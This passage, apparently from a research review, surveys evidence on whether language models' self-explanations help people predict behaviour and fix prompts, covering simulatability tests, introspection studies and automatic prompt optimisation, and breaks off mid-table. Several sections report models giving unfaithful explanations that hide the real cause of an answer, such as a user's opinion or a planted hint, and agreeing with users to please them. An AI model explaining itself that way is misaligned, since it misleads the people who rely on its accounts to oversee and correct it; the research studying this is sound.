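Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose going beyond a single question to a conversation in which the model works out what the user does and doesn't understand and adapts its explanations, as a good teacher would. They call this "agentic" because the model takes the initiative, and they contrast it with inspective methods, in which researchers open up a model and examine its parts.

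Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. In one, a team trains a model on the full history of its project, including experiments, code changes, failures and the developers' discussions. A developer with a bug could talk to the model, which would suggest hypotheses and point out patterns the team had missed. They observe that developers already learn how a model behaves by prompting it repeatedly, but that nothing in this process informs the model about what the developer needs to know.

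Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can miss important behaviour and depends on a cooperative model, so they prefer inspective methods where the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive. Conversations are also hard to evaluate because the user's questions become part of the method, so two people can get different explanations of the same output. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that it makes causes hard to isolate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation for other people to check.

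This seems less serious for prompt correction than for science, because a developer can test the edit that came out of the conversation. Kim and colleagues name faster debugging as one measure of success, but their paper is a proposal, and they don't test whether debugging gets faster.

### How much self-explanations help with prediction

The best evidence for asking comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They take the gain from the two-phase prediction test described earlier and divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

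Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The reader of the animation script went from 60% to 85%, gaining 25 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 62.5%. A reader who went from 90% to 95% gained only 5 points but would score 50%, because the explanation removed half of the remaining errors.

The questions came from seven data tables. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs and a bank's marketing campaign, and the seventh held moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Mayne and colleagues turned each row into a short description and asked for a yes-or-no style judgement. The changed question came from another row of the same table that differed in at most two features, so it described a realistic case. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude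 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as observers.

Explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Explanations from bigger models helped more within the Qwen family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the commercial models. The subject mattered more than model size, with an average gain of 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

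Some of the remaining error comes from variation between the models' runs. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would score 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall still comes from the explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

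These tasks suit explanation unusually well because each description has a few named features and the answer is one of two options. An explanation that names the features that mattered is easy to apply to the next case. A prompt that produces a bad essay or a broken tool call doesn't come with a short list of features that an explanation could pick from.

### Reasons written before the answer and after it

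Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanation with the attribution methods of the previous section. They put questions about Wikipedia passages to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, collected several kinds of explanation for each answer, and had GPT-5-mini predict the model's answer to another question on the same passage. They expressed the attributions, which came from MExGen, in words, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

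| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Asking the model afterwards, which is what most people mean by asking why, did much worse than quoting the most influential sentence. The chain of thought did best, but not necessarily because it revealed how the model worked. In one case, the reasoning included a fact about the passage, that it never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted from this that the model would decline to give the office's founding date. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chain of thought to predict the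 other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama. The test also used new questions rather than edited versions of the old ones, so the results are an imperfect guide to correcting prompts.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers have long tested models' self-explanations by running a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues brought wide attention to the problem of unfaithful explanations with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which found that models read the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. In 2025, *Reasoning Models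 Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the finding to models that reason at length before answering.

A newer model's chain of thought can still fail to show why it answered as it did. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted hints in logic problems for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A second model that read the chain of thought caught only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

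Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had answered as they did. Some of the prompts contained a personal story from Reddit and the user's opinion about whether its author was in the wrong. When that opinion had changed the verdict, Qwen3-8B mentioned it 1% of the time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. For hints added to exam questions, the corresponding rates were 9% and 38%. A user who asked either model why it had agreed with them would almost never learn that their own opinion was the cause, although deleting the sentence that stated it would have removed its influence.

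Mayne and colleagues object that these tests depend on models following planted hints, which happens less often as models improve. Such a test could eventually have nothing to measure in a model whose explanations were still poor. The omissions also occur without planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 runs. A user who believed the stated reason might have added an instruction to avoid popular shows, when they only needed to reorder the list.

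### Edits the model suggests for itself

A user could ask the model what change to the prompt would change its answer, instead of asking for its reasons. This question is more useful, and the user can check the reply by running the changed prompt.

An earlier paper by the same lead author, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), is much less encouraging about this approach. It used tasks with so few possible inputs that the researchers could record a model's answer to every one and see exactly where the answer changed. One task, with 1,920 possible inputs, asked whether a person earns more than $50,000, given only their age and education. The researchers then asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, to alter a description so that their own answer would change.

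The models nearly always succeeded in changing their own answer, but they changed the input far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a house it had valued below $1.5 million into one it would value above that, 46% of the time it chose the most extreme house in the data, which had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an edit doesn't show which feature was decisive or how much that feature had to change. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of replies gave the smallest sufficient change.

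Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest edit that would flip the answer. On the income task, the share of edits that did so fell from 97% to 36% on average, because the models now changed too little. Rewording the request in 20 ways made no real difference for Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for this check. The boundary between that model's answers was also stable, since 91.4% of its failed income edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

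Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text.

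The 2025 study found no such link with general ability, perhaps because the tasks differed. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review is a small edit that works, whereas the income task requires the model to place an exact threshold on a scale. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close an edit was to the original, and couldn't check whether a smaller one would have worked. Fixing prompts probably involves both kinds of edit. Changing "hooked on" to "love" is like editing a review, but deciding how strongly to word an instruction is closer to finding a threshold.

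How the user asks also affects the explanation. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that human annotators had marked, but they flipped the answer less often. The extra step therefore made the explanations more plausible and less faithful. Asking within the original conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings.

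### A benchmark of self-prediction

Even if models can't reliably find an edit, they might still be able to judge one that someone else proposes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* tests this along with eight other kinds of question, such as how often a feature will appear in the model's output or which part of a prompt matters most. The correct answers come from running the model repeatedly on prompts about maths, coding, safety and social bias.

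Raw scores can flatter a model. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. The benchmark therefore compares each model with a dummy predictor, which knows the overall pattern of the model's behaviour but nothing about the particular example:

skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

The dummy always gives the more common answer to yes-or-no questions and the average for rates. A model that scores 95% in the example above therefore has a skill of zero. The 18 models tested had some skill but could improve a great deal. Their ranking did not simply follow general ability, as some smaller models were better than several of the strongest at predicting whether an edit would change their answers.

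In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to predict how an edit to a prompt would affect its code. The researchers asked it five times for a Python function that returns the largest element of a list. It wrote an explicit loop twice and called Python's built-in max function three times. When they added an instruction to introduce three helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", all five new programs used a loop. Shown both prompts, Opus predicted that the edit would make no difference, reasoning that it would probably still call max and give the helper variables dummy values. The prediction scored zero because the most common behaviour had changed from calling max to writing a loop.

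The reasoning is sensible, and many programmers would have guessed the same. Five samples are also very few. If the edit had no effect, all five edited programs would still be among the seven with loops about one time in 12. The evidence is stronger in a second case, where the researchers added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem and GPT-5.5's answer went from 623 to 622 in 9 runs out of 10. GPT-5.5 too had predicted no change. Anyone who asked either model whether the edit was safe would have been wrongly told that it was.

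### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training doesn't specifically reward models for explaining themselves accurately, which may be why they do it poorly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using exam questions with hints. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without each hint, then trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. The model got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training, largely because it almost always predicted no change, and 83.4% of the time afterwards.

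Hase and Potts trained the chain of thought itself. A model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly. Training then favours the rewritten reasoning over the original. On the logic problems, the share of hint-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

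Training did not stop the model from following hints. In one example, a user described a woman who had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and added that they didn't think it was a big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b argued that the offence was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it still agreed, but it wrote in its reasoning that the act was clearly inconsiderate and continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Anyone reading the reasoning could now tell that the user's opinion was the sentence to remove from the prompt.

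The improvement was mostly limited to planted hints, across which a score that balances hits against false alarms rose by around 35 points. For ordinary variations on a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from its reasoning. For hints that argued against an option, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. This could be a problem for prompt correction, since standing instructions are often prohibitions.

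Karvonen and colleagues had a broader aim. They trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using findings from a pipeline that had already investigated thousands of odd outputs. Each explanation lists the causes, the edits that support them and the hypotheses that failed. According to the explanation for the animation script, renaming either "max" or "min" alone removed most of the errors, but adding a comment to explain the two parameters left the error rate at 73%. A developer would want to know this, because adding a comment is an obvious thing to try.

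The trained models didn't learn to produce explanations of that quality. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked them to predict the effect of new edits. The untrained Qwen models' explanations helped none of them. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, which could already predict fairly well from the prompt and output alone. The trained models had learned to describe specific experiments confidently, but often got the results wrong. On the Reddit stories, Qwen3-8B went from almost never attributing its answer to the user's opinion to doing so more than 80% of the time, whether or not the opinion had made a difference.

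This finding conflicts with the positive result from Mayne, Kang and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. The positive result concerned explanations of judgements on a few listed features, while the negative one concerned explanations of surprising behaviour on messy, realistic prompts. People correct prompts because of surprising behaviour, so the negative result is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect. However, it covers explanations from only two Qwen models, neither of which was among the strongest models available.

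### Whether a model has inside knowledge

The argument for asking the model itself, instead of another model, rests on privileged access, the idea that a model can use information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. A good self-explanation doesn't prove that the model has this access, because it may be a sensible guess from the text that any reader could make.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced a larger normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. The advantage was consistent but small, and borrowed explanations delivered around 90% of the benefit. The outside models were explaining their own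 answers and had never studied the original model, so an observer who had watched it answer a few thousand questions might have done better than they did.

*Looking Inward* (2024) uses a stricter test. Researchers collect data on how model A behaves, then train both A and an outside model, B, on the same data to predict that behaviour. If A still predicts itself better than B does, it must have some advantage other than the data. The test also needs to be repeated with the roles swapped, because A might predict better just by being the more capable model.

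*Looking Inward* found that models had an advantage in predicting their own outputs, but not in judging the influence of hints. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that these models showed strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning. It also argues that such tests should control for how similar two models are, since a model might predict a very similar model almost as well as it predicts itself. Results from Li and colleagues, who trained several models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features represent, fit that concern. Llama-3.1-8B described the features better than a 70-billion-parameter model from its own family, but the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B.

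Li and colleagues found a large self-advantage on hints. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted its own response to the removal of a hint 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same task. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test in both directions with a Qwen and a Llama model of the same sizes, using about 24,000 examples of varied prompt edits, and found no advantage in either. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may first have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour, which takes far more data when the edits are varied. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* found no consistent advantage either. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although a self-advantage did appear when the researchers paired Qwen with a different model.

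In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how it had behaved before training, with an added penalty to limit changes in its behaviour. Its behaviour still changed a little, so on some questions the explanations in the training data no longer fitted. In those cases the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Copying the training data would have produced explanations that matched its old behaviour. The effect disappeared without the penalty, when behaviour drifted further. They also altered the model's internal states and found that changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction.

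The results suggest that training can connect a model's explanations to its behaviour in narrow tasks, but that the connection weakens or vanishes when the prompts and edits are varied. Someone correcting a real prompt therefore has little reason to prefer asking the model that made the mistake, and could instead show the prompt and output to the most capable model available. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits on the Qwen models about as well as those models did after training on their own behaviour. But when it had to explain the verdicts on the Reddit stories, it attributed them to the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference.

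## The case for running tests instead of reading explanations

A developer who can ask a model about its behaviour can also send it an edited prompt and see what happens. GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading statement would not change its answer to an arithmetic problem, but ten runs were enough to show that it did. Sceptics therefore consider explanations an unnecessary step for someone fixing a prompt, since an explanation is at best a prediction of what an edit will do, and trying the edit takes little effort.

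On this view, developers should put their effort into gold labels, which are answers known or agreed to be right. With 100 labelled requests, a developer can score any new prompt and catch an edit that fixes one request but breaks three others. The labels stay useful when the developer switches to another model. An explanation may not carry over, since hiding one set of words changed the articles Llama wrote about a headline, while hiding a different set changed OLMo's. A program can also use the labels to search for better prompts overnight.

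The case for running tests is strongest for prompts that run thousands of times. It is weaker for one-off requests, such as a student asking Copilot to plan a day out, because the student has no labelled examples to test against and no reason to make any.

### Testing one behaviour thoroughly

Karvonen and colleagues investigated the misread animation script with a pipeline called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. Its four steps show what careful testing of a single fault involves.

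1. Sample. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of responses go forward. The screener also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question never changes afterwards.
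3. Investigate. An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects a new batch of responses and receives the new behaviour rate. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to rule out rival causes.
4. Verify. A judge model reads the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

For the animation script, the fixed question was whether the response treated "max" as the upper limit of the function's output. Renaming the parameters cut the yes answers from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. If the renaming had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries. Further edits with other names showed that the meaning of the names mattered, rather than the renaming itself.

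An investigation with 30 responses per edit cost about $1.90 at Anthropic's prices. The experiments accounted for $0.96, five readings by the judge for $0.75 and screening for $0.20. A lighter version, with 10 responses per edit and one reading by the judge, cost about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, which the researchers hosted themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims that a specific edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claims true or false using the 50-point and 15-point thresholds mentioned earlier and discarded anything in between. With 30 responses per prompt, an edit with no effect would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of moving the rate by 50 points. When another agent repeated the edits from a short description, about 90% of the results replicated.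 These checks are much stricter than the ten samples per word in the headline study by Goethals and colleagues.

### Letting a program search for the prompt

CHIVE finds the cause of a behaviour and leaves the rewriting to the developer. Automatic prompt optimisation can skip finding the cause and search for any prompt that scores higher. The developer supplies a scoring rule and labelled examples split into training, validation and test sets. In the simplest version, a program gives a language model a few training examples and prompts it to write an instruction that would produce those answers. The program scores the instruction on the validation set, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and repeats. The developer then scores the best instruction on the test set, which the search did not use.

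DSPy, a programming framework, made this kind of search practical for applications that call a model several times. The developer specifies each call's inputs and outputs, and DSPy searches for the prompt text. One of its optimisers, MIPROv2, tries combinations of instructions and worked examples, using the scores so far to choose the next combination.

A score shows that a prompt failed but gives no hint about what to change. ProTeGi, a method from 2023, therefore adds written criticism. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the steps that methods of this kind share:

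1. Run the current prompt on a few training examples.
2. Show a language model each question, the answer it received and the correct answer, and ask how the answer should change.
3. Ask how the prompt should change so that the answers improve in that way.
4. Have the model rewrite the prompt accordingly.
5. In many versions, score the new prompt on the validation set and keep it only if it does better.

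The name "textual gradient" comes from an analogy with ordinary training, in which a gradient shows how to adjust a model's parameters to reduce its error.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave the diagnosing model more to read. The model receives the program's trace, including reasoning, tool calls and tool results, along with any text from the scoring process, such as a compiler's error message. In each round, GEPA runs one prompt on a small batch of examples, has a model diagnose the results and rewrite the prompt, and reruns the batch with the new prompt. If the score rises, GEPA tests the new prompt on the full validation set and adds it to a pool. It chooses the next prompt to edit from those that do best on at least one validation example, so a prompt that handles an unusual case well stays available.

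One of the test programs answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version adds instructions to avoid paraphrasing the question and to search for whatever is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

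Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using an average of 3,936 runs per benchmark. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs, although it beat GEPA on one set of competition maths problems. GEPA needed 243 to 1,179 runs to match GRPO's best validation scores. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7.

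These results complicate the case against relying on explanations. GEPA replaces human guesswork with automatic testing, but it gets its ideas for edits from written accounts of why the program failed. Explanations might therefore help a machine correct prompts even if people gain little from reading them.

### How much the written diagnoses contribute

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed the diagnoses to see what would be lost. Chen's program wrote prompts from randomly chosen examples and kept whichever scored best on validation. On GPT-4.1 mini, it tied with GEPA at an average of 61.1, up from 50.2 with no optimisation. It also used 55% fewer runs, and the average cost, including the final test, was $7.70 compared with $11.34. The individual benchmarks were less even:

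| Benchmark | Original prompt | GEPA | Generate and select |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |

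Each figure comes from a single selected run, so small gaps mean little. GEPA's lead on HotpotQA shrank from 6.0 points to 1.3 when Chen raised the simple method's budget to 6,120 runs, close to GEPA's 6,871. Some lead would be expected there if reading the trace helps to locate a mistake in a chain of steps. On PUPA, the diagnoses may have lowered GEPA's score. Its prompt was 6,074 characters long, full of exceptions drawn from particular failures, and scored lower than the simple method's 1,459-character prompt.

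Chen's program also lacked the other parts of GEPA's search method. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the diagnoses but replaced one of those parts with a rule that always edited the top-scoring prompt, the average gain on four benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the diagnosis. They kept the overall search procedure fixed and varied what the diagnosing model saw and how the program chose among its rewrites. Qwen3.5-9B did both the tasks and the diagnosing on five benchmarks.

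| What the diagnosing model saw | How the program chose a rewrite | Average gain on the test set, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | Quick test on three examples | 8.0 |
| Random mix of failures and successes | Quick test on three examples | 3.6 |
| Random mix of failures and successes | A model's judgement, then the quick test | 2.2 |
| No examples | Quick test on three examples | 4.5 |
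| No examples | No quick test | 1.4 |

Most of that 8.0-point gain from reading failures came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was about 1.5 points from reading failures and 2.5 from writing prompts blind and testing them. Sceptics can reasonably cite this as support, though a 9-billion-parameter model may be poor at diagnosing anything.

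### Diagnoses that are useful but false

An optimiser's diagnosis can lead to a better prompt without being true. Melcer and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet read its own answers alongside supposedly correct ones that they had altered, then rewrite the prompt to match them. If the method worked by finding what had gone wrong in each answer, the altered answers should have made it fail, but they caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of three benchmarks. The main comparisons would have detected a large drop about 79% of the time, so a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

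Melcer and colleagues think the rewrites helped mostly by giving general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers within the length limit. This advice is sound whichever label the model was given.

They also traced the origin of one very successful prompt. The benchmark, Web of Lies, consists of puzzles about who is telling the truth, and the answer for a character can be yes, no or unknown. The prompt contained the false claim that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This claim arose from a batch in which Claude had answered "unknown" throughout. A second model, acting as critic, labelled all three characters in one puzzle as truthful, although one character's status was impossible to determine, and the next diagnosis turned that mistake into a general rule.

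Accuracy improved because Claude gave up too often and "unknown" was rarely right. When the diagnosing model had the true labels, it usually wrote a milder and more accurate instruction to try several approaches first, but Claude often gave up anyway. So the false rule was based on a correct observation about Claude, and a developer could have learned something from reading the diagnosis. But the rule would lower accuracy on puzzles where "unknown" was often the right answer.

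An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024), replaced a model's real errors with artificial ones and concluded that optimisers have trouble identifying why the target model fails.

Correct diagnoses seem to matter more when an agent has to avoid a specific mistake. *BenchTrace* (2026) checked whether agents had noticed a failure, found the step where it happened and named the right cause. Agents that did all three were significantly more likely to avoid the failure later. Those that found the step but not the right cause tended to do worse. These are correlations, and some failures may be easier to diagnose and to avoid. Still, the difference from the puzzle results makes sense, because general advice can raise a score across many questions but may not prevent a particular wrong tool call.

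### Keeping only explanations that correct an error

Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, make explanations pass a test before using them. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the model's errors on training questions, group similar ones and pick a typical error from each group.
2. Have a person write an explanation of the error and show it to the model with its original answer. If the new answer is still wrong, the person revises the explanation, and after several failures moves on to another error in the group.
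3. Have GPT-4o mini condense the surviving explanations, between 4 and 11 of them, into 50 candidate summaries.
4. Choose the summary whose effect on the model's internal state is most like that of the explanations, and place it at the start of every future prompt.

The chosen summaries averaged 162 tokens. The method needs access to the model's internal states to group the errors and choose the summary, so it can't run as described on a closed commercial model.

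Avsian and colleagues tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Compared with asking for a chain of thought alone, FLEx raised average accuracy by 8.7 points on CounterBench, a set of what-if questions, and by 1.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It raised accuracy by 11.8 points on ReasonIF, which checks whether a model's reasoning follows formatting instructions, and removed 83% of one 32-billion-parameter model's remaining errors there. On GSM8K, sampling five answers and taking the most common one gained more, 3.6 points, without using explanations, but it required five runs per question.

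When GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and nobody tested them, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on CounterBench, 8.3 on GSM8K and 0.5 on ReasonIF. People wrote the tested explanations, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from testing and how much from who wrote them.

The check is also easy to pass on CounterBench, where every answer is yes or no, because a model told that it was wrong may just switch answers. In one example, the model's reasoning concluded that an event would still occur, but its answer was "no". The human explanation attributed the error to a mistaken assumption about causes and didn't mention this contradiction. It still passed because the model changed its answer to "yes".

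### Why tests still need hypotheses

Defenders of explanations reply that somebody has to decide which edits to test. Deleting each line of the 50-line animation script in turn, with 30 samples per deletion, would take 1,530 generations. This might have identified the faulty function, but it would not have tested new names for the parameters, and the number of possible rewordings is unlimited. The CHIVE agent could stop after 15 edits or fewer, using at most 480 generations, because it started with hypotheses about the cause.

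Sceptics can answer that such ideas are now easy to get. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzling behaviours whose causes other researchers had reported after using an activation reader. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get roughly the right cause of an odd behaviour. However, they knew the reported causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. One of the causes was also faulty training data, which a prompt edit can't remove.

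If good guesses are easy to produce, the hard part is telling which one is right, and testing does that well. Several recent methods therefore treat explanations as candidates. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) has a model propose three to five competing causes for a failed research experiment, each with evidence and a fix. A separate critic then ranks them, because a model tends to favour its own ideas. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) pairs failures with similar successes so that the diagnosing model can look for what separates them. In *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025), a model marks the words in the prompt that it identifies as causing the errors, and the optimiser edits only those.

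A prompt can also pass its tests by luck. Chen's best prompt for GPT-4.1 mini on IFBench scored 96.7% on the validation examples and 51.5% on the test set. The prompt that scores highest among many candidates wins partly because it happens to suit a small validation set, and searching for longer can make this worse. On LiveBench-Math, extra runs raised the validation score and lowered the test score. More labelled examples would reduce the problem, but they are often what developers have least of.

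A result in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) is too small to show that understanding can substitute for the missing labels. An AI agent kept notes on which changes had helped or hurt, and finally chose a prompt it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test questions, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of four questions.

Even a large and reliable effect can have an unclear cause. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless additions to a prompt that would lower the score. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The researchers read the responses and found that most ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A developer who saw only the score would probably conclude that the trivia had disrupted the model's mathematics.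 Deleting the trivia would restore the score, but a developer who knew about the placeholder could also reword the instruction, which might protect the prompt against other distractions.

Knowing why a model fails can also show that searching for a better prompt is pointless. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found that structured prompt search produced no statistically significant gains in accuracy on frontier reasoning models. It argues that a better prompt can fix problems of protocol (roughly, how the model should carry out the task) but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If knowledge is missing, the developer needs to give the model documents to consult or switch to a stronger model. When the score is still flat after thousands of runs, the developer can't tell from it whether the model lacks a fact or the search hasn't yet found the right words.

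## Whether explanations help people predict a model or only make them more confident

Editing a prompt requires predicting how the model will respond to the new wording. An explanation improves that prediction only if it gives the reader a more accurate picture of the model. Otherwise, if an edit based on it works, it does so by luck, as when a false rule about logic puzzles happened to stop Claude from giving up too early.

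Much of the evidence so far comes from studies in which language models read the explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured their Normalized Simulatability Gain with five models as observers, and Karvonen and colleagues used five models as predictors. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), researchers turned to models because studies with people are hard to run on a large scale. But people still correct many prompts themselves, and the few studies that tested people had less encouraging results.

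### An early test with students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments designed to isolate what explanations add to people's predictions. One small neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a person's details whether they earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted a model's outputs, studied explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again.

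The design avoided some flaws in earlier studies. The model was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, so a student who always predicted the correct answer would do no better than chance. Students also had to make a prediction for every item, because otherwise an explanation could score well by helping with only a few easy ones.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods and grouped their data in two ways, which gave 20 comparisons. Only two were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. LIME, which scores each feature's contribution, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. A method that showed students a similar example from the model's training data raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the other methods may have had effects that the study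 was too small to detect.

Knowing that a word is enough to produce an output doesn't help someone editing a prompt predict what will happen if they remove the word. For example, a model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and an explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. Students then had to predict the rating of an edited sentence in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had changed. The explanation didn't help them because it only covered sentences containing "bittersweet".

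Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions, so asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor way to tell whether it did.

### Predicting GPT-4's answers

In January 2026, Hong and Roth reported a similar test of a language model's own explanations. GPT-4 answered 50 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some unstated knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. It explained its answers either in a chain of thought or afterwards. Each question had seven changed versions, three from language models and four from fixed types of edit. The 28 participants, all students and mostly frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without the explanation of its original answer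 and then with it.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
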